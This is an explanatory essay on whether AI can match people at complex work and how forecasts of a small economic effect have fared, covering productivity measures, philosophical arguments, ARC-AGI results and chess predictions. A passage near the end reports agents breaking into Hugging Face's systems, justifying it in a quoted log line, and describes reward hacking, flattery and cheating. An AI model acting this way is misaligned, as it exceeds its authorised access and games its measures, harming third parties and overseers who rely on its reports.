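# Whether AI can do complex work at human level, and how predictions of a minor economic impact have fared

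## What do the sceptics claim, and what would show them wrong?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that once required human thought, such as translating a contract, writing a program or reading an X-ray. Most of the recent argument about it concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn statistical patterns from very large amounts of text and generate new text from them. Sceptics claim that AI will never match people at complex work and that it will change the economy little. Many people hold both views, and public debate tends to treat them as a single doubt, but they are separate claims. Each has stronger and weaker versions, which call for different evidence.

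Published forecasts of how much AI will add to yearly growth over a decade range from 0.1% to 30%, according to *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (Shenk, 2026). A government that borrows in expectation of 30% risks a debt crisis if AI adds only 0.1%. If it instead plans for 0.1% and AI adds 30%, it could face mass job losses with an unemployment system designed for much smaller shocks.

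### The claim about ability

An AI system works at human level on a task when qualified judges rate its output at least as good as that of a competent professional given the same task. If a solicitor and an AI system each draft a lease from the same instructions, and experienced property lawyers find the AI's lease no worse, then the system drafts leases at human level. This doesn't show that the system could do the solicitor's job. A task is one piece of work with a result, such as the lease, while a job is a set of tasks plus responsibility for how they fit together. The solicitor also has to find out what the client wants, notice if the lease conflicts with a mortgage, and answer for any mistakes.

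The strongest sceptical claim comes from Landgrebe and Smith (2025), who argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* that an AI equal to human intelligence is mathematically impossible. They describe human intelligence as a capability of a complex dynamic system, the brain and nervous system, and say that no one can model such a system mathematically in a way that would let it run on a computer. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2024) objects that Landgrebe and Smith show only that such an AI is impossible in practice with current mathematical techniques. Other techniques may be found, and a machine may not need a perfect model of the brain to do the brain's work.

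Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, is a prominent defender of that weaker position, "not with present methods". *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he left Meta for his own startup because he thinks large language models are a dead end. The Chinese technology outlet IT之家 sets out his supporting calculation in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026). A large model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens (roughly, words) at about three bytes each, or something like 100 terabytes, which is nearly all the public text on the internet. A four-year-old has taken in about the same amount through the optic nerve, at some two megabytes a second over about 16,000 waking hours. LeCun concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI. But the calculation counts raw bytes, and video is far more repetitive than text, so it shows that children have another source of information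 but not how much useful information that source provides. In Seoul in October 2026, according to IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), LeCun granted that language models do very well at programming and mathematics. He based his case on the physical world, arguing that no car yet drives itself everywhere, although a teenager learns to drive in a few hours.

The claim "not soon" is weaker still. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026. It asked about a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in it, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming it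 does arrive, the experts' median date was 2050. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments, said 2047. An AI could reach human level on thousands of tasks, in the sense of the lease example, and still fall well short of this standard.

### The claim about the economy

Economists mostly state the second claim in terms of productivity. Labour productivity is output per hour worked. A bakery that turns 40 hours of work into 200 loaves makes five loaves an hour. For whole countries, output is adjusted for inflation, as the research organisation RAND explains. Total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of output growth that more labour and more capital do not explain. If the bakery buys a second oven and its staff then make six loaves an hour, labour productivity has risen because of the oven. If the same staff reach six loaves an hour with the old oven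 by reorganising their morning, the gain is TFP. The National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025) explains that labour productivity divides output by hours alone, while TFP divides it by both hours and capital.

One forecast can therefore produce two quite different numbers. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025), a compendium of such estimates, includes an OECD team's forecast that AI will add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to American TFP growth, which the team also expresses as 0.4 to 0.9 points of labour productivity growth. (Growth that goes from 1.5% to 2.5% a year rises by one percentage point.) Two groups can appear to disagree only because one reports TFP growth and the other reports labour productivity growth.

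This claim also comes in stronger and weaker versions. Hardly anyone argues that AI will have no economic effect at all. In the best-known forecast of almost no effect, the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would raise total factor productivity (TFP) by at most 0.71% over ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points a year.

A milder position is that AI is an ordinary technology. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who named this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), count electricity and the internet as ordinary too. Both are general-purpose technologies, which are used across the economy, keep improving and prompt further inventions, as electricity led from the lamp to the factory motor and the refrigerator. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to have transformative effects, but over decades, because diffusion, the spread of a technology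 into use, takes far longer than invention. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts lean the same way. Asked how AI would rank among technologies by 2040, they gave 35% to "technology of the century", the level of electricity, and another 35% to the two levels above it.

The mildest sceptical claim is that AI won't cause explosive growth, which *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) defines as gross world product growing by more than 30% a year. Someone can doubt both this and the 10–15% annual growth that OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* attributes to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and still expect the biggest boom in living memory.

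### How small is small?

Growth rates are hard to judge by eye because they compound. If an economy would have grown at a rate *g*, and AI adds *x* to that rate every year, then income after ten years is ((1 + *g* + *x*) / (1 + *g*))^10 times what it would otherwise have been. American GDP, the value of everything the country produces, grew by about 2.4% a year from 2021 to 2025, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026). With *g* at 2.4%, the formula gives these results.

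| Extra growth each year | What $100,000 of national income becomes in ten years | Gain due to the extra growth | Same gain in years of ordinary growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $126,800 | – | – |
| 0.07 points | $127,600 | 0.7% | 0.3 |
| 0.5 points | $133,100 | 5% | 2 |
| 1 point | $139,700 | 10% | 4 |
| 10 points | $321,900 | 154% | 39 |

An extra 0.07 points of growth a year would, after a decade, put the country only three and a half months ahead of where it would otherwise have been, which no one would notice. Half a point a year would matter much more. The information technology boom of the late 1990s added about 0.65 points a year to American TFP growth, by an estimate that Karger and colleagues cite. The slowdown that has worried economists since then is of similar size. ITIF's *Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine?* (2025) puts American labour productivity growth at 2.3% a year from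 1947 to 2007 and 1.6% afterwards. If productivity had grown as fast from 2005 to 2019 as it did from 1995 to 2004, American GDP would have been about $4.2 trillion higher at the end of 2019, according to the MIT Task Force on the Work of the Future's *Understanding and Addressing the Modern Productivity Paradox*. So a forecaster who expects half a point a year from AI is predicting an effect comparable to that of computers and the internet arriving in business, which should not be called minor.

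The table covers only ten years, so it doesn't show a disagreement about long-run growth. According to Shenk, past general-purpose technologies mostly had a level effect, meaning that countries became permanently richer but growth then returned to its old rate. Some economists think AI could raise the growth rate itself by doing research, which would speed up the supply of new ideas. Two forecasts can therefore match for every year to 2035 and still differ enormously for 2050.

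### Neither claim implies the other

Narayanan and Kapoor base their case on the possibility that AI could match experts and still change the economy slowly. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they write that they expect slow effects even if abilities keep advancing rapidly, because the speed of change depends on laws, organisations and habits. They also cite Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 essay on what 2026 would look like, which they call "eerily accurate" about the technology. The essay was mostly wrong about the direction of the social effects, as Kokotajlo has conceded.

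Economists as a group seem to hold a similar view. Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 of them between October 2025 and February 2026, asking separately about AI's abilities and economic growth. On average they gave a 61% chance to moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030, yet their median forecast for GDP growth was 2.5% a year, barely above the recent rate. When they were told to assume the rapid scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and does them as cheaply and reliably as people do now, their forecast rose to 3.3% for the late 2020s and 3.5% for the late 2040s. The reason they gave most often for not forecasting faster growth was that AI would spread slowly and unevenly, as electricity, cars and personal computers did.

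The opposite combination, AI that falls short of experts but changes a great deal, is just as coherent. Electric motors changed a great deal without equalling a professional at anything. For AI, Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek calculated in 2023, in a passage Cunningham quotes, that if AI makes cognitive workers 30% more productive and cognitive work is 60% of the economy, output rises by 18%. Spread over ten years, that is about 1.7 points a year. This requires AI to save experts time, not to equal them, though it assumes that all cognitive work benefits. In GATE, a model of AI and growth by the research group Epoch AI, growth may pass 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of useful tasks. GATE's builders meant it for qualitative insight, and its lead author, Ege Erdil, does not expect such growth in the next ten years. Even Landgrebe and Smith leave room for large benefits. Their publisher's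 summary, which Mind Matters quotes in *New Routledge Book on AI* (2023), refers to "a great deal that AI can achieve which will benefit humanity".

The independence has a limit. Cunningham (2026), in the draft *Taking AGI Literally*, argues that "things would go bananas" if computers could do literally everything that people can. It is hard to see how the economic effect could then stay near zero for long, unless the machines cost too much or governments kept them out of use. Cunningham had also argued, in 2025, that forecasters mostly agree on the economics and differ over what AI will be able to do. Karger and colleagues tested this on their survey answers and found that experts differed more over what very capable AI would do to the economy than over whether it would arrive. Their evidence is better because they asked the same people both questions, but in the survey's rapid scenario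 AI can do most human tasks rather than all of them, so the finding does not cover Cunningham's extreme case.

### When has a forecast failed?

To score a forecast, one has to know what it predicted, on which measure and by when, and whether that date has passed. A good example is the $400 bet between the economists Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford and Robert Gordon. Brynjolfsson bet that American productivity growth in the private nonfarm business sector would average over 1.8% a year from the first quarter of 2020 to the last quarter of 2029, and Gordon bet that it would not. The average for the 2010s was 1.1%, according to *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*, so Brynjolfsson needed growth to speed up by more than 60%. Marketplace's *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom* (2025) reported growth of 2.7% for 2024, but even several good years would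 not settle the bet before the figures for the end of 2029 are in.

Acemoglu's forecast dates from 2024 and covers ten years, so in December 2026 it can be off course but cannot yet have failed. It can also be out of date. Forecasts of this kind multiply measured quantities, such as the share of tasks that AI can help with. If one of these has changed since, the calculation no longer supports the forecast, though the forecast might still come true for other reasons. ITIF quotes Bill Gates as predicting in 2025 that within ten years people would not be needed "for most things". This optimistic forecast also cannot fail before 2035.

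The bet is about all productivity growth, whatever causes it, so a win for Brynjolfsson would not prove that AI caused the growth. Gordon himself, according to *The Coming Productivity Growth* (2021), expected a small lift because the pandemic pushed firms to digitise. Acemoglu's number, by contrast, covers only AI's contribution. Official productivity statistics do not separate that out, so even in 2034 someone will have to estimate it, and the estimate will be open to argument.

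One clear counterexample would refute a claim that AI will never have some ability, but no amount of waiting would confirm it. A claim that AI can't do something with present methods is testable only if its defenders specify those methods in advance. Otherwise, they can attribute any success to a new method. Probabilistic forecasts are even harder to refute. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a median of 2050 but also a one-in-four chance of 2039 or earlier, so an early arrival would count against their forecast without refuting it outright.

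The ordinary-technology view is the hardest to score. Narayanan and Kapoor say the world in 2027 will look much like it did in 2025, and they decline to offer a scenario for 2035 or 2045. Some of their predictions could fail, such as that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting elections and other geopolitical events, but these are about AI's abilities and have no end date. On the economy, they insist that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind. Evidence about how many people work with AI, for how long, and on what could count against them.

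## Why have people argued that machines can never do the hardest human work?

People claimed that machines would never match humans at complex work before any machine could do much of it. Philosophers published the first detailed arguments in the 1960s, and some of these apply to every possible computer. Recent critics mostly accept that a capable machine is possible but argue that today's language models are the wrong way to build one. One way to judge whether an argument is relevant to complex work is to ask which tasks it predicts machines will keep getting wrong, since anyone can check whether they do.

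Some famous arguments about what machines lack don't imply that they will fail at any task. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room, using a rule book to answer written questions in Chinese so well that people outside take him for a native speaker. Searle concluded that the man understands nothing, and that a computer running a program understands nothing either. He may be right, but his argument assumes that the answers are good, so it doesn't show that a computer would do the work badly. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra said in 1984 that asking whether machines can think is about as relevant as asking whether submarines can swim. *Submarines, Swimming, and Confident Wrong Answers* (Bryson, 2026) applies his remark to language models. Arguments that machines can't be conscious may matter a great deal for how people should treat machines,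 but they also give no reason to expect worse work from them.

### Skill that no one can write down

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at Berkeley, argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that a program made of rules could never become an expert. At the time, programmers built AI by writing out facts and rules for a machine to apply. Dreyfus argued that skilled people don't work that way. A learner driver changes gear at the speed the instructor named, while an experienced driver goes by the feel of the engine and the road and could not state a rule for it. Adding more rules doesn't help, he argued, because each rule applies only in the right circumstances, and recognising those circumstances takes another rule, without end. He thought people escape this regress because their bodies, purposes and upbringing, which a rule-based program lacks, make some features of a situation stand out as relevant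 before any reasoning starts.

Dreyfus's argument implies that rule-based programs should do well in small, closed worlds and break down outside them, and he was largely right about the programs he was describing. In the 1980s, companies built "expert systems" from rules they collected by interviewing specialists, and many of these systems proved brittle and expensive to maintain.

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi observed in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that we know more than we can tell. People can pick out a friend's face in a crowd, for example, but can't say how they do it. The economist David Autor applied this idea to jobs in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014). He reasoned that a programmer can automate a task only by specifying its steps, and that people can't spell out the steps of many tasks they do. Computers should therefore take over bookkeeping,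 filing and repetitive assembly, and leave people the work that needs judgement, common sense, persuasion or dexterity. This fitted the American labour market well, since clerical and production jobs in the middle of the pay scale had been shrinking while professional jobs above them and service jobs below them grew.

Autor saw two ways around the paradox. Engineers can simplify the surroundings until the tacit skill is no longer needed, as when they lay out a warehouse for robots. They can also let the machine learn from examples, though in 2014 he thought this worked only some of the time.

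### What learning from examples changes

A model that learns from examples starts as a large set of numbers, called weights, with random values. A training program gives it an example, such as a photograph of a sparrow or a sentence with the next word hidden, and compares its output with the right answer. The program then adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. After a huge number of these corrections, the model can recognise sparrows in photographs it wasn't trained on, although no one programmed in a description of a sparrow. Another method, reinforcement learning, requires only a score for each attempt. The model attempts a task many times, and the training program strengthens whatever led to high scores.

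Dreyfus's and Autor's arguments depend on the premise that someone must write down the rules of a skill before a machine can perform it. Learning from examples makes that premise false. A machine that learns this way still follows rules for multiplying and adding numbers, but nobody has to give it the rules of the skill. If experts have left a record of their work, a model can learn from it what the experts could not have explained. Autor has accepted this, and in *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs* (2024) he described AI as the reverse of older software, good at tasks that rely on tacit knowledge but unreliable with facts and fixed procedures.

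Each argument is still partly right. Some tacit knowledge leaves no record, such as how hard a physiotherapist presses on a sore shoulder, and a model has no data on it until someone measures it. Reinforcement learning can sometimes replace the record, but only where someone can score the result, which is easier for a computer program than for a marriage counselling session. In the 1992 edition of his book, Dreyfus conceded that his objection to rules doesn't apply to learning networks, but he raised a new objection, that any set of examples fits many different generalisations. People settle on similar ones because they have similar bodies and needs, so a machine that has neither may generalise in ways that people find bizarre. If he is right, we should expect strange errors on unfamiliar cases, as several of today's critics do.

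### Arguments from mathematics

Learning from examples does nothing to weaken two other arguments, because they apply to anything a computer runs, including a trained network. The older one starts from a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 about formal systems, which are sets of axioms with mechanical rules of proof. Suppose that a formal system F includes elementary arithmetic and is consistent, meaning that no one can derive a contradiction in it. Gödel showed how to construct a sentence G that amounts to "F does not prove this sentence". F cannot prove G, and so G is true. The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas argued from this in *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961):

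1. Any computer that produces mathematical truths is equivalent to some formal system F.
2. If F is consistent, the computer cannot produce F's sentence G.
3. A human mathematician can see that G is true.
4. Therefore no computer is equivalent to a human mind.

The physicist Roger Penrose extended the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989). He reasoned that if no computation can match a mathematician's insight, the brain must use physics that no computer can simulate.

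The usual reply, which the philosopher Hilary Putnam gave in 1960, is that the mathematician can show only that *if* F is consistent, then G is true, and F can prove that too. To assert G outright, the mathematician must know that F is consistent, and no one could know this of a system complicated enough to match a human mathematician. Alan Turing had already objected in the 1940s that theorems of this kind limit only machines that never make mistakes, and nobody expects mathematicians to be infallible.

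Read strictly, the argument predicts only that a machine will fail to prove its own Gödel sentence, which no job requires. But if Penrose is right that mathematical insight is beyond computation, we would expect AI to stall at research mathematics, where insight matters most, and it hasn't. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentions that the company's GPT-5.6 Sol model proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem about networks of points and lines.

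The second argument, from complex systems, is that no one can model the brain mathematically in a way that runs on a computer, so no computer can equal it. In a 2022 review, Walid Saba called Landgrebe and Smith's argument perhaps the strongest ever made against human-like AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* points out that the argument also assumes engineers can build a general AI only by emulating in software the kind of system that produces human-level intelligence.

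The argument depends heavily on what "complex" means. Simon (2023) lists seven features that together make a system fully complex in the book's sense. One is a reliable supply of energy, which generally keeps the system from settling into equilibrium. Another is a shifting boundary between the system and its surroundings. A third is chaos, in which a tiny initial difference can grow into a large one. Brains have these features, and so do many of the settings in which people work, such as markets and families.

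Even if no one can model such a system, engineers probably don't need to emulate one. Weather is chaotic, so no forecaster can say whether it will rain on a particular afternoon two months from now, but a simulation can still produce realistic weather. Likewise, no one could compute what a particular solicitor will write next Tuesday, but a machine that drafts leases only has to write one that other solicitors would accept. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* suggests that a perfect model might even be unhelpful, and quotes the statistician George Box's remark that all models are wrong but some are useful. Developers built language models by fitting them to text, not by modelling the brain. And if the difficulty lies in the surroundings, people face it too, since no estate agent has an adequate mathematical model of the housing market.

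Landgrebe and Smith do make a claim that can be checked by observation. Simon reports their conclusion that machines will not master human language or social life. The claim about language is hard to defend now that chatbots converse fluently on almost any subject, unless "master" means something much stricter than it does when people say a foreign colleague has mastered their language. The claim about social life is more open, because calming a frightened patient or sensing that a client is about to walk out takes more than fluent sentences. A theorem about complex systems is a poor way to find out whether a machine can do these things.

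### Unfamiliar cases

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued for more than two decades that neural networks learn the wrong thing from their examples. His clearest demonstration, in *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), trains a small network to copy binary numbers, using only even numbers, which all end in 0. A person who sees a few of these examples guesses that the rule is to copy, and answers 1111 with 1111. The network answers 1110, because the last digit was always 0 in training. Marcus concludes that networks learn patterns that hold within the range of their examples instead of general rules. Because real work keeps producing cases outside that range, he argues, networks alone will be unreliable. He proposes combining them with symbolic methods, the older kind of programs that follow explicit rules.

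A model trained on most of the public internet encounters far fewer cases outside its range than Marcus's small network did. That answers his objection in practice for familiar work, but leaves open what happens when a problem really is new. François Chollet, an AI researcher, focused on novelty in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that with enough training data, a developer can get a system to almost any level of skill at a fixed task, so a high score on a familiar task is no evidence of intelligence. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it knew beforehand and how much experience it needed. On this view, a system that owes its skills to large amounts of data should fail at a problem unlike anything in that data, even one that an untrained person finds easy.

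Chollet built a test to look for that failure. In ARC-AGI, the solver gets a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Models did badly on it for years. On ARC-AGI-2, a harder edition, the winning score in the yearly competition was only 24% in 2025. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that it was 91% in December 2026.

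A further edition, ARC-AGI-3, appeared in March 2026 and consists of small video games without instructions. The player gets a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a list of permitted actions, but no stated goal (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). The score compares the number of actions the AI takes on each level with the number people took on their first attempt, and 100% means finishing every level of every game at least as efficiently as the human baseline. The best verified score for a leading model was 0.51% in March and 7.78% in July. In September, GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the same model scored 99.9% with OpenAI's own harness.

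A harness is the software around a model that controls what it sees, what it can keep in memory and which tools it has. In July, OpenAI found that changing two settings could triple GPT-5.6 Sol's score. One let the model keep its earlier reasoning, and the other compressed the older parts of a long session so that the model didn't lose them. Sol then finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first. The low scores had partly measured the effect of playing without a memory, which would handicap a person as well. Other harnesses also guide the model's approach. Zeng and colleagues' harness, for instance, makes the model write out each game's mechanics as a program, test the program against what happens and plan with it. This advice would suit any unfamiliar game, and employers care about what the whole system can do, even if a sceptic can object that a clever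 harness adds its designer's understanding of the games.

Other evidence suggests that the adaptation is real. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system whose weights were not trained on the test games. Its AI agents try short bursts of actions and keep notes on which rules they have confirmed or ruled out. The system scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3, running on a single graphics card without internet access. The claim that present methods can't adapt to a new problem is therefore out of date, at least for puzzles with a definite solution.

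Chollet's point about efficiency holds up better. GPT-6 Astra's score of 62.7% cost $26,000, and ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* plots scores against cost per task because the organisation counts efficiency as part of intelligence. His definition also accounts for experience before the test, and a language model is trained on the equivalent of many lifetimes of reading. The remaining argument is that AI will handle novelty, but expensively, which is a weaker claim than that it will fail.

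These results also partly support Marcus, because the best systems mix networks with symbols. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger built a solver with no neural network, which searches for short programs that explain the grids. It scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for a few thousandths of a cent each. Combined with the network that had won the year before, it scored 31.53% on the competition leaderboard. Frieder's much stronger system, which scored 87.22%, also writes and tests programs, but it uses a language model to write them. Marcus was right that explicit programs would help, but engineers did not have to supply the symbolic part by hand.

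### Unreliable work

By 2026 Marcus was putting more weight on reliability. In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, published that November, Marcus (2026) wrote that language models still follow instructions poorly. He also pointed to what he calls the Klarna effect, after the Swedish payments company, in which firms make extravagant claims about AI and then hire people again. He allows that reliability may be improving, but doubts that it is improving fast enough to justify the money invested. Most of the article is about that investment, and he admits that high company valuations lasted much longer than he expected. The fall in AI share prices he describes is weak evidence of what AI can do, since a company can lose money while selling excellent work. He is guessing when he suggests that AI-written code might have caused a large Microsoft outage.

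A separate argument is that small error rates compound over long jobs. If a job has *n* steps, each step independently goes right with probability *p*, and a single error spoils the result, then the whole job goes right with probability *p*^*n*. At 99% per step, a job of 100 steps succeeds about 37% of the time, and at 99.9% it succeeds about 90% of the time. An AI system could therefore do impressive work on short tasks and still be useless for long ones.

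In talks from 2023, Yann LeCun used the same formula, with words in place of steps, to argue that a model that writes one word after another must drift into error as its answers get longer. That prediction failed, since models that write out long reasoning before they answer do better on hard problems than models that answer at once. The formula holds only if errors are independent and no one corrects them, but a model can correct some of its errors by rereading its work. If checking corrects nine errors in ten, a system's accuracy per step rises from 99% to 99.9%, and its chance of getting 100 steps right rises from 37% to 90%.

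So the argument predicts that AI will fail at long jobs in which mistakes are hard to notice until it is too late. This is the easiest of the sceptical arguments to test, because anyone can give a system the same job a hundred times and count its mistakes. A fair test would count the professional's mistakes as well.

### The physical world

LeCun's main argument in 2026 is that language models do well at programming and mathematics because the sequences there are predictable, while most of what happens in the real world is much harder to predict. For example, no one can predict where each leaf on a tree in the wind will be a second from now. To act competently, a person or a robot has to ignore most of that detail and predict the part that matters, such as whether a glass will fall if the tray tips. LeCun concludes that AI needs a "world model", a system that learns physical regularities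 and causes, predicts what each possible action would lead to, and chooses an action on that basis. Dina reports that his startup, AMI, is building such models. In the design he published in 2022, the model predicts a simplified description of what comes next.

The main reply is that engineers can go beyond text by training networks on video, recordings of people operating robots, or millions of attempts in a simulator, and then connecting a language model to those networks. LeCun might call some of these systems world models, in which case the two sides disagree mainly about what to build next.

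LeCun's argument gives clear reason to expect machines to fail at physical work. In Seoul, according to IT之家, he pointed out that no one has yet made a robot that can do a task without any training for it. If he is right, machines will struggle with the work of electricians, nurses and surgeons for as long as developers rely on language models. The argument gives much less reason to expect them to fail at writing a tax opinion or a computer program, where the material is already text. It also doesn't support the claim that machines will never do the hardest work, and LeCun himself is trying to build a machine that would disprove that claim.

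### "Distorted intelligence"

Daron Acemoglu, who forecast in 2024 that AI would have a very small economic effect, made a broader case against present methods in a July 2026 essay, *Will AI Replace Workers? Not If We Build It Right*. He argued that human and machine intelligence differ in kind, because people reason from a few examples, experiment and learn from one another, while AI finds patterns in enormous amounts of data. He thinks it is a mistake to force one to imitate the other, and would rather give teachers a tool that predicts which pupils will struggle than try to replace the teachers. He grants that AI has done remarkable things in programming and in reading medical scans under laboratory conditions, but thinks it is far from reliable enough to automate whole jobs. Fortune (2026) reported a similar view in June, that AI is not yet great at hard tasks and that huge productivity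 gains from automation would need something close to artificial general intelligence.

The fact that a machine works differently from a person does not show that it will do worse. A pocket calculator adds in a way that no person does, and it adds better. The claim about reliability is stronger, and in the autumn Acemoglu offered an explanation for it.

In *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter*, Acemoglu (2026) describes how AI companies use reinforcement learning to train one large model on many separate skills, such as coding, legal work and advanced mathematics. They score each skill with an imperfect measure, such as user approval or the share of simple tasks completed. Acemoglu suspects that the model overfits, meaning that it gets better at earning the score at the expense of what the score was supposed to measure. He also suspects that each new skill may unpredictably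 distort the model's performance elsewhere, because every round of training adjusts all its weights. The result would be "distorted intelligence", which combines impressive abilities with cheating, flattery and confident wrong answers. He acknowledges that the models are too opaque for anyone to be sure.

Acemoglu's main example is an incident in which OpenAI's agents, while pursuing a task, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In one log of the agents' reasoning, an agent noted that the break-in was outside the intended scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." In the Norwegian version of the article, Agenda Magasin's *Vi har bygget en motor uten å sørge for at bilen kan* (2026), Acemoglu likens the AI to a car with a good engine whose steering and brakes don't work. Most people, he writes, instead picture a supercar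 that has developed a will of its own and wants to take the wheel from an inferior driver. He recommends simpler measures that are harder to game, and models confined to clearly defined fields such as legal work.

Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, answered Acemoglu on Twitter in October and collected the discussion in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans 2026). The first of the seven questions it covers is about ability. Acemoglu argued that pursuing goals independently is no sign of intelligence, since plants and insects do it too, and that real intelligence is general and well adapted to its environment. Gans agreed that people always choose what an AI system is trained to pursue, and can choose badly, but he denied that this makes the system less capable. In a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a machine told to make paperclips turns everything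 it can reach into paperclips. The machine is dangerous because it is "super AND distorted", in Gans's words, meaning that it is extremely able and has a bad goal.

Gans has the stronger argument here. Breaking into another company's systems is difficult work for a skilled person, so the incident is evidence of ability as well as terrible judgement. Acemoglu suspects that models get worse at work they were not trained for as developers add new skills, and evidence of that would support him. ARC-AGI scores improved during 2026, however, although a puzzle game is a poor test of flattery or overconfidence.

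Acemoglu's argument is more persuasive about jobs than about tasks. An agent that finishes an assignment by breaking into someone's server may have completed the task, but any employer would say it had failed at the job. Gans answers that people are distorted too, and that societies have learned to live with them. He would rather deal with harm as it appears than confine AI to safe fields in advance, which he thinks would stifle experiments and leave the remaining ones to a few companies. (He notes that he is biased, because strict rules would probably ban his own startup's product.) But societies manage untrustworthy people largely through references, contracts and the threat of dismissal or prison, none of which obviously works on software. Until something does, a firm may have to keep a person in charge of work that an AI system could otherwise do alone.

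## How have predictions of what AI could not do fared?

Some predictions about the limits of computers are now old enough to check. The best-known ones concern chess and driving, and people usually exaggerate them when repeating them, which makes the sceptics look more foolish than they were. Optimists have also been wrong, for example when they predicted early dates for driverless cars and advised that we stop training radiologists. Probabilistic forecasts from a fixed group of people are fairer evidence than any of these stories.

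### Chess

In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, prove an important new theorem and write music that critics valued. *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965) compared these forecasts with what programs could do. The chess program that Simon had written with two colleagues lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves in 1960, and Dreyfus wrote that five years later "no chess program can play even amateur chess".

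Dreyfus reported one game and described the chess programs of his day. He did not assert that no program could beat a ten-year-old, although a common retelling, which appears on a page from the Swiss university EPFL, says he did. His description was soon out of date. In 1967 a group at MIT challenged him to play a new program, MacHack VI, and he lost. *MacHack Attack* quotes Herbert Simon, who watched the game, as calling it "a real cliffhanger between two woodpushers", meaning weak players. Dreyfus later admitted the defeat "a trifle gracelessly", according to The New York Review of Books.

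Dreyfus's actual 1965 prediction was bolder than the one in the retelling. He thought digital computers could handle rote tasks and simple formal ones, such as noughts and crosses. He expected them to make little progress on chess and go, which have too many possible moves to check, and none on open-ended activities such as translating ordinary language. Significant progress on any of these, he thought, would require "computers of an entirely different sort", and the only existing prototype was the human brain.

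Dreyfus's prediction about digital computers failed. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 (*Higher Games*, MIT Technology Review, 2007), was a digital computer, and so are the machines that now translate contracts and novels. Dreyfus had quoted the mathematician Claude Shannon's hope for a computer that would work with "patterns, concepts, and vague similarities". Neural networks arguably do this, but they run as software on ordinary chips. Dreyfus was right to doubt Simon's forecast that a computer would win the chess title within ten years, since it took forty.

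Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, made a different mistake in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979). He predicted that no chess program would be able to beat any player. Retellings often omit his qualification that a program might do so if it were generally intelligent and not only a chess program. Such a program, he wrote, might say that it was bored with chess and wanted to talk about poetry. He called this speculation and warned that his opinions might change.

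Deep Blue could do nothing except choose chess moves. As Davis pointed out in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, it could not even answer the question "What is checkmate?" Davis was writing after Kasparov won his first match against Deep Blue, and he thought that Hofstadter was right in a deeper sense, because Kasparov had won by stepping back from the game to work out the program's weaknesses. A year later that was not enough, and Kasparov lost the rematch. Davis had allowed for this possibility, and argued that a reasoner who can abstract would still be far more creative and adaptable than one who can't. That may be true, but it is a claim about intelligence in general, and the prediction was about chess. Hofstadter and Dreyfus were wrong to assume that a machine would need something like a human player's mind to play like a champion.

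### Driving in traffic

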